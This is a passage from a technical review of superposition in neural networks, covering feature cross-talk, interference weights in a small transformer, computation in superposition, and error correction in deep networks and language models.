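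If the two features never occur together, the error disappears. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occurred together tended to interfere with each other, with opposite signs where possible, while features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions. Features also often formed small groups, such as pairs, triangles and pentagons, with each group in a subspace perpendicular to the others. A feature then gets cross-talk only from the few others in its group, so several cross-talk terms are less likely to add up on the same input.

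Positive cross-talk passes through the ReLU unless a negative bias removes it. In a regular pentagon, each direction overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31, so when one feature is active at 1, the outputs for both neighbours are 0.31 instead of 0. A bias of −0.31 would remove this error, but it would also lower the correct output from 1 to 0.69. Longer directions can compensate for this, but they also increase the cross-talk. Removing all cross-talk from a single active feature while still outputting 1 for a true value of 1 requires a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45. A true value of 0.5 then comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes out as 0. The trained networks had a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions, a compromise between these errors.

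The network also has to decide which features get how much room. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer neurons than features. Here $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The answer depends on the fourth moment $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, which is large when most of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. Once the lengths of the directions are at their best values, a little more capacity for feature $i$ lowers the loss at the rate

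$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = 2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2$$

If $k$ is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, the denominator grows with $C_i$. Each further increase in capacity helps less than the one before, so it is best for features of similar importance to share dimensions. If $k$ is below 3, each further increase helps more, so the best solution is to give the $m$ most important features a whole dimension each and drop the rest.

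Sparse features easily meet the condition for sharing. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and then takes a random value from an interval centred on zero, has $k = 9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active on less than 60% of inputs. At 5%, $k$ is 36. Suppose there are four features this sparse, with importances of 10, 1, 1 and 0.01, and only two dimensions. The formula gives the first feature a whole dimension, the next two half a dimension each, and the last nothing. The last feature would need an importance of about 0.11 to get any capacity.

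The exact thresholds are specific to this model. When Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with other nonlinearities, they again found dedicated, shared and dropped features. But in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, which had six features in three dimensions, a feature could stay in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

### When cross-talk helps

So far, cross-talk has been an error. It can also be part of the signal. Suppose two features always have the same value $x$, and the network gives both the same direction in a single dimension, with length $1/\sqrt{2}$. Then $h = \sqrt{2}\,x$, and each feature's reading is

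$$\underbrace{x/2}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{x/2}_{\text{cross-talk}} = x$$

Both readings are exact, although each feature has a capacity of 1/2. Removing the cross-talk would halve the readings. The arrangement also has a smaller weight decay penalty, since its squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 for two separate directions of length 1.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, looked for such constructive interference in data with realistic correlations. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and recorded which occurred in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained a network of the same form as the one above to compress and recover these records.

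The word "Beatles" shows how the network used the correlations. The network hardly recovered the word when it was the only one in the input, but on real text the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles". When similar words occurred without it, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading, so the same feature relied on cross-talk in some contexts and on filtering in others.

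In effect, the network infers "Beatles" from context more than it stores the word. This works on typical text but would presumably fail on a passage that mentions the band among unrelated words. That can be a good tradeoff when the network's loss is averaged over typical text.

Elhage and colleagues had also tested correlated features, and their networks tended to keep them perpendicular. The difference probably lies in the data. Their correlated features switched on together but with independent strengths, so once both were active, the value of one was little help in predicting the value of the other. In the word records, a feature is either present or absent, and related words are good evidence of its presence.

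How much a network relies on constructive interference also depends on layer width and the weight penalty. With 200 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that related words formed clear clusters of similar directions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but came back when training included weight decay. Their explanation is that filtering needs a direction of roughly unit length for every feature, so the squared weights add up to about $d$, while recovering the features from their shared variation needs a total of only about $m$. The clusters are a plausible case of weight economy because they depended on the penalty when width was held fixed.

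Many words could still be recovered only with filtering. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words, by the fairly loose standard of explaining half their variance. Another 4,073 words met that standard only with a nonlinear readout. Prieto and colleagues don't fully explain when each mechanism dominates, and a network that reproduces its input may use its dimensions differently from one that predicts the next word. Even so, the result shows that overlap doesn't necessarily cause errors. A circuit that removed all the overlap around "Beatles" would make the network worse, so a useful circuit has to distinguish misleading cross-talk from cross-talk that carries evidence.

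### Which of these need a separate circuit?

Most of these ways to reduce interference need no additional component. Sparsity and correlation are properties of the data. Dedicated dimensions, dropped features, opposite directions and clusters are all choices of $W$, and the negative bias is a setting of $b$. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the output ReLU in a similar toy model as an error-correction mechanism. The ReLU does remove errors, but it is part of the readout that every feature needs anyway. Searching for a head or neuron dedicated to managing interference would not reveal any of this.

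Elhage and colleagues found one arrangement in which a separate neuron suppresses interference. They trained networks to compute the absolute values of many features with a smaller number of ReLU neurons. In some of these networks, two features shared a neuron unequally, for example with input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the neuron's activation is 2. This adds the correct 1 to the first output, but it also adds 4 to the second output, which should be 0. If only the second feature is active, with a value of −1, the activation is 1/2, which gives the correct 1 on the second output and an error of only 0.25 on the first. Another neuron corrects the large error by pushing the second output below zero whenever the first feature would interfere, and the final ReLU then sets that output to zero.

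In this shallow network, the suppressing neuron acts directly on the output, so its benefit is a direct effect. If there were another layer between the neuron and the output, the same suppression could have a total effect without a direct one, like the eraser in the earlier example.

The three features at 120° show what else an extra circuit could do. When two of them are active, the simple readout gets their values wrong, but both can still be recovered from $h$. Subtracting the lowest of the three readings from all of them and multiplying by 2/3 gives the exact values, even if the two features are unequally strong. A single ReLU per feature can't do this because it requires comparing the readings, but an extra layer of neurons could. When all three features are active, the same operation gives each value minus the smallest of the three, and that smallest value can't be recovered from $h$.

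Extra computation can therefore correct a poor reading, but it can't recover information lost to the overlap. On larger problems, a more elaborate readout can need considerably fewer dimensions than a simple one. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear readout to work for every combination of $k$ active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as $k^2$. Under suitable conditions on the directions, a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of $h$ needs only about $k\log(d/k)$ dimensions. These results show what is possible, but they don't establish whether training produces anything like the better decoder when a network has to compute on overlapping features over many layers.

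In a transformer, the need for a separate circuit should also depend on which component reads the residual stream. An MLP neuron applies a nonlinearity right after reading, so it can filter out some cross-talk. An attention head has no such filter on the content it moves. Once its attention weights are fixed, it copies a linear function of the normalised stream, including any cross-talk in the directions it reads. The head cannot remove this cross-talk itself, but an earlier MLP layer might.

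## Which connections in a network are only interference?

When two layers each represent more features than they have dimensions, the connections between those features overlap because they all pass through the same small weight matrix. The resulting connection between two features, called a virtual weight, can be large even though nothing in the training data favoured it.

### How one connection creates others

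Suppose a task requires a single connection of strength 1, from feature A in one layer of a network to feature B in the next. The network can store it in the matrix $W = b\,a^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors in the directions of the two features. If another feature A′ overlaps with A by 0.3, and B′ overlaps with B by 0.3, the same matrix also creates three connections that the task does not require: A′ to B with strength 0.3, A to B′ with strength 0.3, and A′ to B′ with strength 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

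Chris Olah described the general case, which he calls weight superposition, in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Write $W^*_{ij}$ for the intended strength of the connection from feature $j$ to feature $i$. If the matrix simply adds up all the intended connections, the virtual weight from feature $l$ to feature $k$ is

$$V_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,(b_k \cdot b_i)\,(a_j \cdot a_l)$$

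The term with $i = k$ and $j = l$ is the intended connection, and all the others come from overlap. Each of these is usually tiny, but there can be many of them. If 80,000 connections of strength 1 pass through 256 dimensions in random directions, each adds a random amount of roughly 1/256 to an unrelated virtual weight. Together they add about √80,000/256, or 1.1, which is as large as an intended connection. Training can arrange the directions to overlap less than random ones, so the interference in a real network should be smaller.

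It can't avoid the problem altogether, though. A bottleneck of 256 dimensions between 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 2.1 million parameters, which determine 16.8 million virtual weights. Training adjusts the parameters, so it can't set every virtual weight separately.

### Two definitions

In an informal note whose results they describe as very preliminary, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, propose two ways to say which weights are interference. One compares the network with an ideal version in which features don't have to share dimensions. The interference is whatever remains of a virtual weight after subtracting its ideal value. The other definition uses the loss. Remove one virtual weight, leave everything else in place and measure

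$$\Delta L = L(\text{without the weight}) - L(\text{with the weight})$$

The weight is real if removing it raises the loss by more than some small threshold. Otherwise it is interference.

The definitions can disagree. If an ideal weight is 1 and the compressed network has only 0.7, comparison with the ideal gives −0.3 of interference. The loss-based definition counts the weight as real, because removing it would increase the loss. The definitions also disagree about the network that reconstructed "Beatles" from related words. An ideal copying network would connect each word only to itself, so comparison with the ideal makes every link from a related word interference. The loss-based definition counts many of those links as real because they improve the reconstruction. From here on, "interference weight" has the loss-based meaning, since that definition fits the question of which structure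 helps a network predict.

Ideal weights are also hard to obtain. One could give every feature its own dimension and continue training, but Olah and colleagues warn that the enlarged network may learn connections the compressed one never represented. Working backwards from the formula above is also risky, because the compressed weights may not be a simple sum of the intended connections. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and the next layer should double both. A single weight of 2 does this, whereas adding up the two intended connections gives a weight of 4. Shi and colleagues treat how to separate intended connections from interference as an open question for methods that decompose a network's weights directly.

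### What the toy networks showed

The toy network that copies features through a narrower layer is useful for studying connections because the ideal ones are known. Each feature should connect to itself with strength 1 and to nothing else. The actual virtual weights are the entries of $W^\top W$. Olah and colleagues used 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, and 20 dimensions. If all the directions had length 1, the 9,900 unwanted connections would have a root-mean-square strength of at least 0.2, by the bound on cross-talk from the previous section.

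They then trained a second network from a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sampled data, and plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They had stopped training early because this gave results more like those Anthropic's researchers had seen in small language models. In fully trained networks, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more regular but still didn't agree.

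This copying task is an easy case because real weights are so much larger than interference weights that one could discard the small ones. For a harder case, Olah and colleagues trained networks to imitate $y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, where $A$ is a sparse random matrix and $v$ is a constant bias. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. They found no version in which this overlap remained once training had fully converged.

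The comparison between seeds also depends on features being interchangeable. Nothing in the data favoured one unwanted connection over another, so which ones became large was random. Correlated data can change this. In another of their toy models, features came in two sets of 100 that were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. These weights probably add little to the loss, since the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Because the data determine which pairs can have large interference weights, networks trained from different seeds might well share some of the pattern.

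There is some evidence that different language models share interference, although it concerns features, not individual connections. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) reports counterintuitive interference patterns shared by two small models. Interventions based on these patterns predictably shifted the behaviour of larger Llama and Gemma models. Finding the same connection in two networks is therefore weak evidence that the connection is useful.

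### Looking for interference in language models

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic's interpretability team, encountered this problem in two language models. The method replaces a model's MLPs with a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce their outputs using a large set of rarely active features. The virtual weights calculated between these features were sometimes large even when the features never activated together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no obvious relation to games.

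To filter these out, the team multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two features were active together:

$$V^{\text{weighted}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the source feature and $a_j$ that of the target. After the correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense, and a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee remained. But the correction has a serious weakness for studying housekeeping. If one feature reliably prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their connection a weight of zero. A connection that only suppresses interference could therefore be indistinguishable from interference.

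Neither this filter nor the raw weights show whether a connection lowers the loss. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a transformer small enough to make the calculation feasible. It has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters in total. They trained it on roughly 98 million tokens of English text and code. Because the model has no normalisation layers, each path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

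Turner and colleagues fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP and multiplied out all the paths, which gives six families of virtual weights. In these families, an "input" is either one of the 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions in the text.

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input directly to an output token's logit | 21.0 |
| Input directly to a transcoder feature | 21.0 |
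| Transcoder feature to a logit | 16.8 |
| Input through an attention head to a logit | 83.9 |
| Input through an attention head to a transcoder feature | 83.9 |
| Pair of inputs to an attention score | 104.9 |

There are about 331 million of these weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. Together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, they reproduce the original model's output exactly.

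### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed, whether for better or worse. If $a$ is the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits, and $p$ is the list of output probabilities, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

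The variance weights each token by its probability. It uses the Fisher information of the output probabilities to give a second-order approximation to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero variance, which is correct because the probabilities don't change.

For a weight $w$ that goes straight to the logit of one token $j$, the formula reduces to

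$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. This is why a large weight can have hardly any effect. Suppose the source is a token that makes up one in a thousand positions. A weight of 2 to a continuation with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 2 × 10⁻⁹. A weight of only 1 to a continuation with a probability of 10% has an effectiveness of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, more than 20,000 times as much.

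Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, the same quantity as $\Delta L$ in the toy models. It is positive for a weight that improves the predictions and negative for one that makes them worse. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so even the sign can take up to a billion tokens to estimate. For weights that go straight from the current token to a logit, the change at each occurrence of that token has an exact form:

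$$\Delta\ell = \log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-w})\right) + \begin{cases} w & \text{if } j \text{ is the actual next token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

### From "IN" to "utions"

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict a final "E" after "IN". The direct path from the input gives its largest boost to " Mrs", the path through attention to "ely" and the path through the MLP to "ATION". But all three paths also boost "E", which has the highest total when their contributions are added.

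The direct path combines the effects of the token and its position. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" alone goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Since "utions" is never the actual next token, only the logarithm in the formula above remains, and it is always negative for a positive weight. Removing the weight would therefore lower the training loss at every occurrence of "IN", whatever the other paths contribute.

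The harm is small because the other paths push "utions" down far enough to keep its probability low. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The top continuations by effectiveness are all in capitals, as expected after "IN", with "T" first and "E" second.

Training could not have increased this weight if the connection had its own parameter, because the gradient at every occurrence of "IN" would have pushed that parameter down. If every virtual weight were separately adjustable and had reached its best value, removing one could never lower the loss, because training could have set it to zero. A weight can therefore be harmful only if training could not adjust it separately or had not finished. The training loss was still falling when Turner and colleagues stopped, so unfinished training may account for some of the harmful weights they found.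 For "utions", shared dimensions are the more convincing explanation, though a large value at random initialisation could also have contributed.

The "utions" weight is the clearest example of the by-product explanation. Turner and colleagues did not use weight decay, but it probably would not have removed this weight, because the weight shares its parameters with useful connections.

The argument is much weaker for a whole neuron or attention head. Training can shrink a neuron's output weights without altering any other neuron. If everything a neuron wrote to the residual stream raised the loss, the gradient would push its output towards zero. Interference weights show that harmful connections persist inside useful components, but they give no reason to expect entire components that only do harm.

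### How common are they?

Some large virtual weights are helpful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes with which Chinese characters begin. Another responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Ranking that feature's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, although some of its most harmful weights still rank fairly high because they are also fairly effective.

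Turner and colleagues found the same pattern when they sampled 1,111 weights from all six families. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. In a middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed and could not be distinguished by effectiveness. The most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

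In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, about 13% had no effect at all, and the remaining 40% or so had a negative mean. Many of these values are too close to zero for the sign to mean much. The amounts differ far more than the counts do. Added up over the sample, the helpful effects came to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats and the harmful ones to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵, about a thirteenth as much. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one.)

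This gives a very rough estimate of how much interference raises the loss overall. Scaled up from the sample to all 331 million weights, the harmful effects total about 0.5 nats, which would be considerable compared with the model's entire improvement of 4.94 nats over guessing uniformly. But the estimate could be far off, because measurement noise makes some harmless weights look harmful, and the effect of removing many weights at once isn't simply the sum of their individual effects.

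Removing ineffective weights together increases the loss only a little. Turner and colleagues deleted virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not trained on.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Deleting the smallest weights instead did considerably worse at every level. Most of the virtual weights therefore contribute almost nothing on ordinary text, even together. They may still matter on unusual inputs. One hypothesis is that interference weights partly cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network produce a wrong answer.

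### Two paths that cancel

One transcoder feature responds to line breaks in blocks of code. Its largest positive inputs come directly from the token's position in the text, which makes little sense for such a feature. Position also affects the feature through the attention heads, and this contribution is almost exactly opposite to the direct one. Plotting one contribution against the other across 271 sample texts gave a slope of −0.993 and an $r^2$ of 0.912. Their sum was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30% of the input required to activate the feature.

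The measurements don't support the conclusion that the attention heads are there to erase an unwanted position signal. Suppose the direct path contributes $c \cdot g$, where $g$ depends on position, and attention contributes $-c \cdot g$ plus a constant. The feature receives the same total whether $c$ is 0, 1 or 10. For this feature, then, the loss doesn't determine $c$, and its value could come from random initialisation or from other uses of the same parameters. Ablating either path alone would also be misleading. It would expose the other path's position signal and might disrupt the feature, so both paths could look important, even though the feature would work much as before if neither carried any position signal.

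Calling this erasure would require evidence that the attention heads remove the position signal from the residual stream generally, not just from the input to one feature. It would also require evidence that the loss is lower than in a network where neither contribution had developed. Turner and colleagues don't claim either.

The connections that do explain the feature are less conspicuous. Words and symbols typical of code, such as "public", push it towards activating through attention. There is a similar push for spaces and other whitespace tokens, but their direct weights are strongly negative, so the feature mostly stays off except at line breaks. These negative weights are among the feature's most effective and helpful. The co-activation filter from *Circuit Tracing* would tend to miss them because the feature is usually off when they act. Turner and colleagues instead recalculate the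 feature's activation without the weight, which also credits connections that keep the feature off.

### How far these results reach

Several of the transcoder's features respond to unrelated things, and the scores leave out the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. A connection that looks like interference could therefore be a useful connection to a badly identified feature. This doesn't apply to the "utions" weight, which connects one token directly to another without a transcoder.

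The model stays dense even after pruning. After 70% of the virtual weights are removed, about 99 million remain, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness takes only an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights, but preserving 99% takes 13.6%. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score for individual weights would improve much on this. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. If the model handles tokens in groups, for instance by language or part of speech, a single connection between two groups shows up as thousands of connections between individual tokens.

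Scoring weights one at a time also misses how they interact. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that fully accounting for $n$ interacting components would require testing all $2^n$ combinations. They instead learn a ranking by gradient descent, keeping a different number of components at each training step, so that each component's score reflects how it works alongside others. Such a ranking might separate helpful from harmful weights in the middle range better than effectiveness does.

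The main limit on these conclusions is that the model has only one layer. Its MLP can counteract interference from the direct and attention paths, but no later layer can respond to interference in the MLP's own output. Deeper networks have many more pairs of components that can interfere with each other, but also later layers that could correct the errors.

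## Do networks correct the errors that interference causes?

In a deep network, errors in one layer's readouts become part of the next layer's input. In a single-layer network, a ReLU that discards small spurious readings can be enough, because no later computation depends on the errors it lets through. In a deep network, each layer passes on the errors it receives and adds its own, so even small errors can eventually overwhelm the signal.

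### How noise leaks between circuits

In a simple setup, one network with $m$ neurons per layer contains $T$ small circuits, each $k$ neurons wide. If $m$ is smaller than $Tk$, the circuits have to share neurons. In this setup, only $z$ circuits are active on any one input, and the others should stay at zero.

Networks don't fully correct the errors that interference causes. An active circuit also drives the neurons it shares with inactive circuits, so reading out an inactive circuit gives a small value instead of zero. If the circuits are spread evenly over the network, this error is typically about $\sqrt{zk/m}$ times the signal.

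The main problem arises one layer later. An inactive circuit has no signal of its own, but its weights are still part of the network's weight matrix, so they multiply the leaked value and pass the result to neurons in the next layer, some of which belong to active circuits. Each inactive circuit contributes only a little noise, but the noise adds up across thousands of them.

Without correction, the errors are multiplied by about $\sqrt{Tk/m}$ at each layer, so they grow whenever $Tk$ exceeds $m$. Suppose a network $m = 10{,}000$ neurons wide holds $T = 4{,}000$ circuits of $k = 10$ neurons each, and two circuits are active. Ignoring constant factors, the error starts at 0.045 and doubles with every layer, so it is larger than the signal by the sixth.

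A negative bias can prevent most of this growth. If small inputs leave an inactive circuit's neurons at exactly zero, noise can only pass through the neurons that an active circuit is using. The error on active circuits at layer $l$ is then about

$$\frac{k}{m}\sqrt{(l-1)\,zT}$$

In the example, this is 0.09 at the second layer and 0.27 at the tenth. The error still grows, but only with the square root of the depth.

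In this design, the neurons that compute also correct errors, so there is no separate correction circuit to find. These neurons don't have to be off much of the time, because two of them can combine into $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is flat below 0 and above 1 and therefore removes small errors around either value.

A network with only one computing layer doesn't need error correction. Its active circuits still leak noise into inactive ones, but no later layer carries that noise back into the active ones. The absence of error correction in a one-layer toy model is therefore no evidence about deep networks, unless the experimenter adds noise to the input to imitate noise from an earlier layer.

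### Layers that only correct

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct networks with separate layers for correcting errors. Each feature is either 0 or 1, at most $s$ features are active at once, and the networks evaluate a logical circuit built from operations such as AND.

One neuron can compute the AND of two features as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, but a separate neuron for every pair would take far too many neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that it switches on when at least two features in its subset are active. They read out the AND of a particular pair by averaging all the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes switch on a few of these neurons, but the averaging keeps the error small.

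The error is still not zero, and stacking such layers can make it grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correcting layer after each computing layer. It works in three steps:

1. Read every feature from the incoming vector, errors included.
2. Write each feature to a new random set of neurons, with a random sign for each connection.
3. Round the value at each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

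Before rounding, each neuron holds a whole number from the active features connected to it, plus the errors of all the features connected to it. These errors largely cancel because the signs are random. The rounding function, which uses eight ReLUs, returns the exact whole number as long as the remaining error is below 1/3.

Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and carries 20,000 features, four of them active. The construction connects each feature to about 50 neurons and each neuron to about 100 features. If every readout is off by 0.01, the errors at a neuron add up to about 0.1, and rounding removes them.

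But the new directions overlap too. On average, an inactive feature shares one of its 50 neurons with an active feature, which shifts its readout by 1/50, or 0.02. If the rounding worked, the correcting layer therefore leaves an error of about 0.02, regardless of the size of the error it received. Because this level is fixed, errors don't accumulate over many layers.

This width leaves hardly any margin. An incoming error of 0.03 would produce an error of about 0.3 at a typical neuron, so rounding would often fail. If the ratio of features to neurons stays the same, the margin grows only with the fourth root of the width. The theorem guarantees that the method works for sufficiently wide networks, which may be wider than any in use.

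The same trade-off limits how many features the network can handle. The error before rounding grows with the square root of the number of features, and it reaches the limit at roughly $m^{1.5}$ features for $m$ neurons (ignoring logarithmic factors). Up to that number of features, a logical circuit of depth $L$ needs a network of depth $2L$, and half of the layers compute nothing new.

A correcting layer of this kind would clearly have a housekeeping role, since it outputs the same features it received and its only benefit is to give later layers cleaner inputs. Removing one from a shallow network might make little difference because the errors would not have built up much.

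The equivalent in a transformer is less clear. In Hänni and colleagues' networks, each layer replaces the previous layer's vector, so the noisy version disappears. A residual stream keeps the noisy version, so an MLP would have to write the negative of the error instead of a clean copy.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Some of the computation might therefore need almost no training. They have no corresponding result for the correcting layers, whose weights they specify by hand.

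### Routing each computation to its own neurons

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) limit interference by choosing where each computation takes place. For each AND the network must compute, they pick a random set of neurons, called an output channel, and connect both inputs to every neuron in it. With a bias of −1, each of these neurons receives 1 if both inputs are active, 0 if one is, and −1 if neither is. The ReLU sets the −1 to zero, and the next layer averages over the channel.

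Channels overlap, so a channel whose own AND is false can still pick up some activity. But any two channels share only a few neurons, and averaging makes the spurious value small. Further ReLU steps set values below one half to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1. This removes the error completely, so as many of these blocks can be chained as needed.

Hänni and colleagues' layer uses the same neurons for a feature in every AND it takes part in, while Adler and Shavit's design sends the feature to different neurons for different ANDs. The second design works best if each feature takes part in only a few ANDs. Features that take part in many need other methods, which make up the more complicated part of the proof.

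Routing reduces the number of neurons needed to compute a million ANDs from on the order of 10,000, in Hänni and colleagues' construction, to on the order of 1,000, leaving out logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit also show that no network can do much better, whatever its activation function. Storing a million features would take only a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of a million, so interference limits a network much more when it computes with features than when it only stores them.

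However, routing does not remove the need for correction. Adler and Shavit add a layer after the output channels, which they say is mainly there to control noise. Both constructions therefore use depth to remove errors. Adler and Shavit also report that later work found output channels in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. This suggests that training can produce the routing half of their design, but it isn't evidence that training also produces the clean-up half.

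### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

A toy model that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025 led to a dispute over whether training can produce computation in superposition. The network receives 100 sparse inputs and has to output the ReLU of each, but it has only 50 ReLU neurons. The naive solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

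Bhagat and colleagues found a different explanation later that year. In the original model, a fixed random matrix embeds the inputs in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection carries them past the neurons. They showed that this connection is equivalent to changing the target from $\text{ReLU}(x)$ to $\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$, where the matrix $M$ mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. Without the mixing term, the model lost its advantage over the naive solution.

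The mixing term probably comes from the slight overlaps between the embedding directions. If so, the 50 neurons did lower the loss by reducing interference, but the experiment had built that interference into the task.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which makes $M$ zero, and varied the loss. With squared error, the network still learned the naive solution. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 functions about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was about 28 times as high as the network's. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution.

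A rough calculation shows why the exponent matters so much. If one input is active with a value of 1, let the network output $c$ for it and leak $0.11c$ into each of the other 99 outputs, which should be 0. (I chose 0.11 to give roughly the measured behaviour.)

| Loss | Total error to minimise | Best $c$ | Error when sharing | Error when ignoring half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $(1-c)^2 + 99(0.11c)^2$ | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
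| Fourth power | $(1-c)^4 + 99(0.11c)^4$ | 0.80 | 0.0075 | 0.5 |

With squared error, the many small interference errors add more loss than sharing removes. Raising errors to the fourth power instead makes these small ones almost negligible, while ignoring an input still adds as much loss as before.

The trained network assigns each input a codeword of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A neuron's input weight is about 0.34 for the inputs whose codewords include it and about −0.02 for the others. To check that the codewords identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations caused by one input to the neurons of another input's codeword. The strongest output was then always the one for that other input. A network built from the codewords and three fitted numbers had a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's.

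However, the outputs are too small, rising with a slope of about 0.81 for positive inputs instead of 1 as in an exact ReLU. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference, since shrinking every output also shrinks its leaks into the others. This is a compromise rather than a correction, because the leaks remain just as large relative to the signal.

Borobia and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two losses in 400 small networks. After training with fourth-power error, cross-talk in the best linear readout was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum. After training with squared error, it was 19 to 32 times the minimum.

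So training can produce computation in superposition, given the right loss. Language models are trained with cross-entropy instead of either of these losses, and it is unclear which one cross-entropy resembles more in this respect. The toy network also has only one computing layer, so it did not need the kind of correction that a deep network would. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether anything like Hänni and colleagues' correcting layers appears in deeper networks.

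### Plateaus in language models

If a language model corrects errors, slightly disturbing its activations should have little effect on later layers. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported activation plateaus in GPT-2 small, which are regions around normal activation vectors where small changes barely affect the output. Janiak and colleagues described similar stable regions in the residual stream that year. In 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the disturbance and the measurement.

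Hänni and colleagues cite the GPT-2 result as weak evidence for error correction. The evidence is weak because a model equally insensitive to every small change would also have plateaus. Error correction has to suppress noise while letting features through, so a model that corrects errors should be more sensitive in some directions than in others.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. For the last token of each of 30 short web texts, they rotated the residual stream at layer 2 by a small angle towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant. They then ran the rest of the model and measured how far this moved the residual stream near the end.

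As the angle increases, the response is small at first and then rises. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which the median response over the 30 texts exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the smaller of the two maximum responses, so both directions were certain to reach it.

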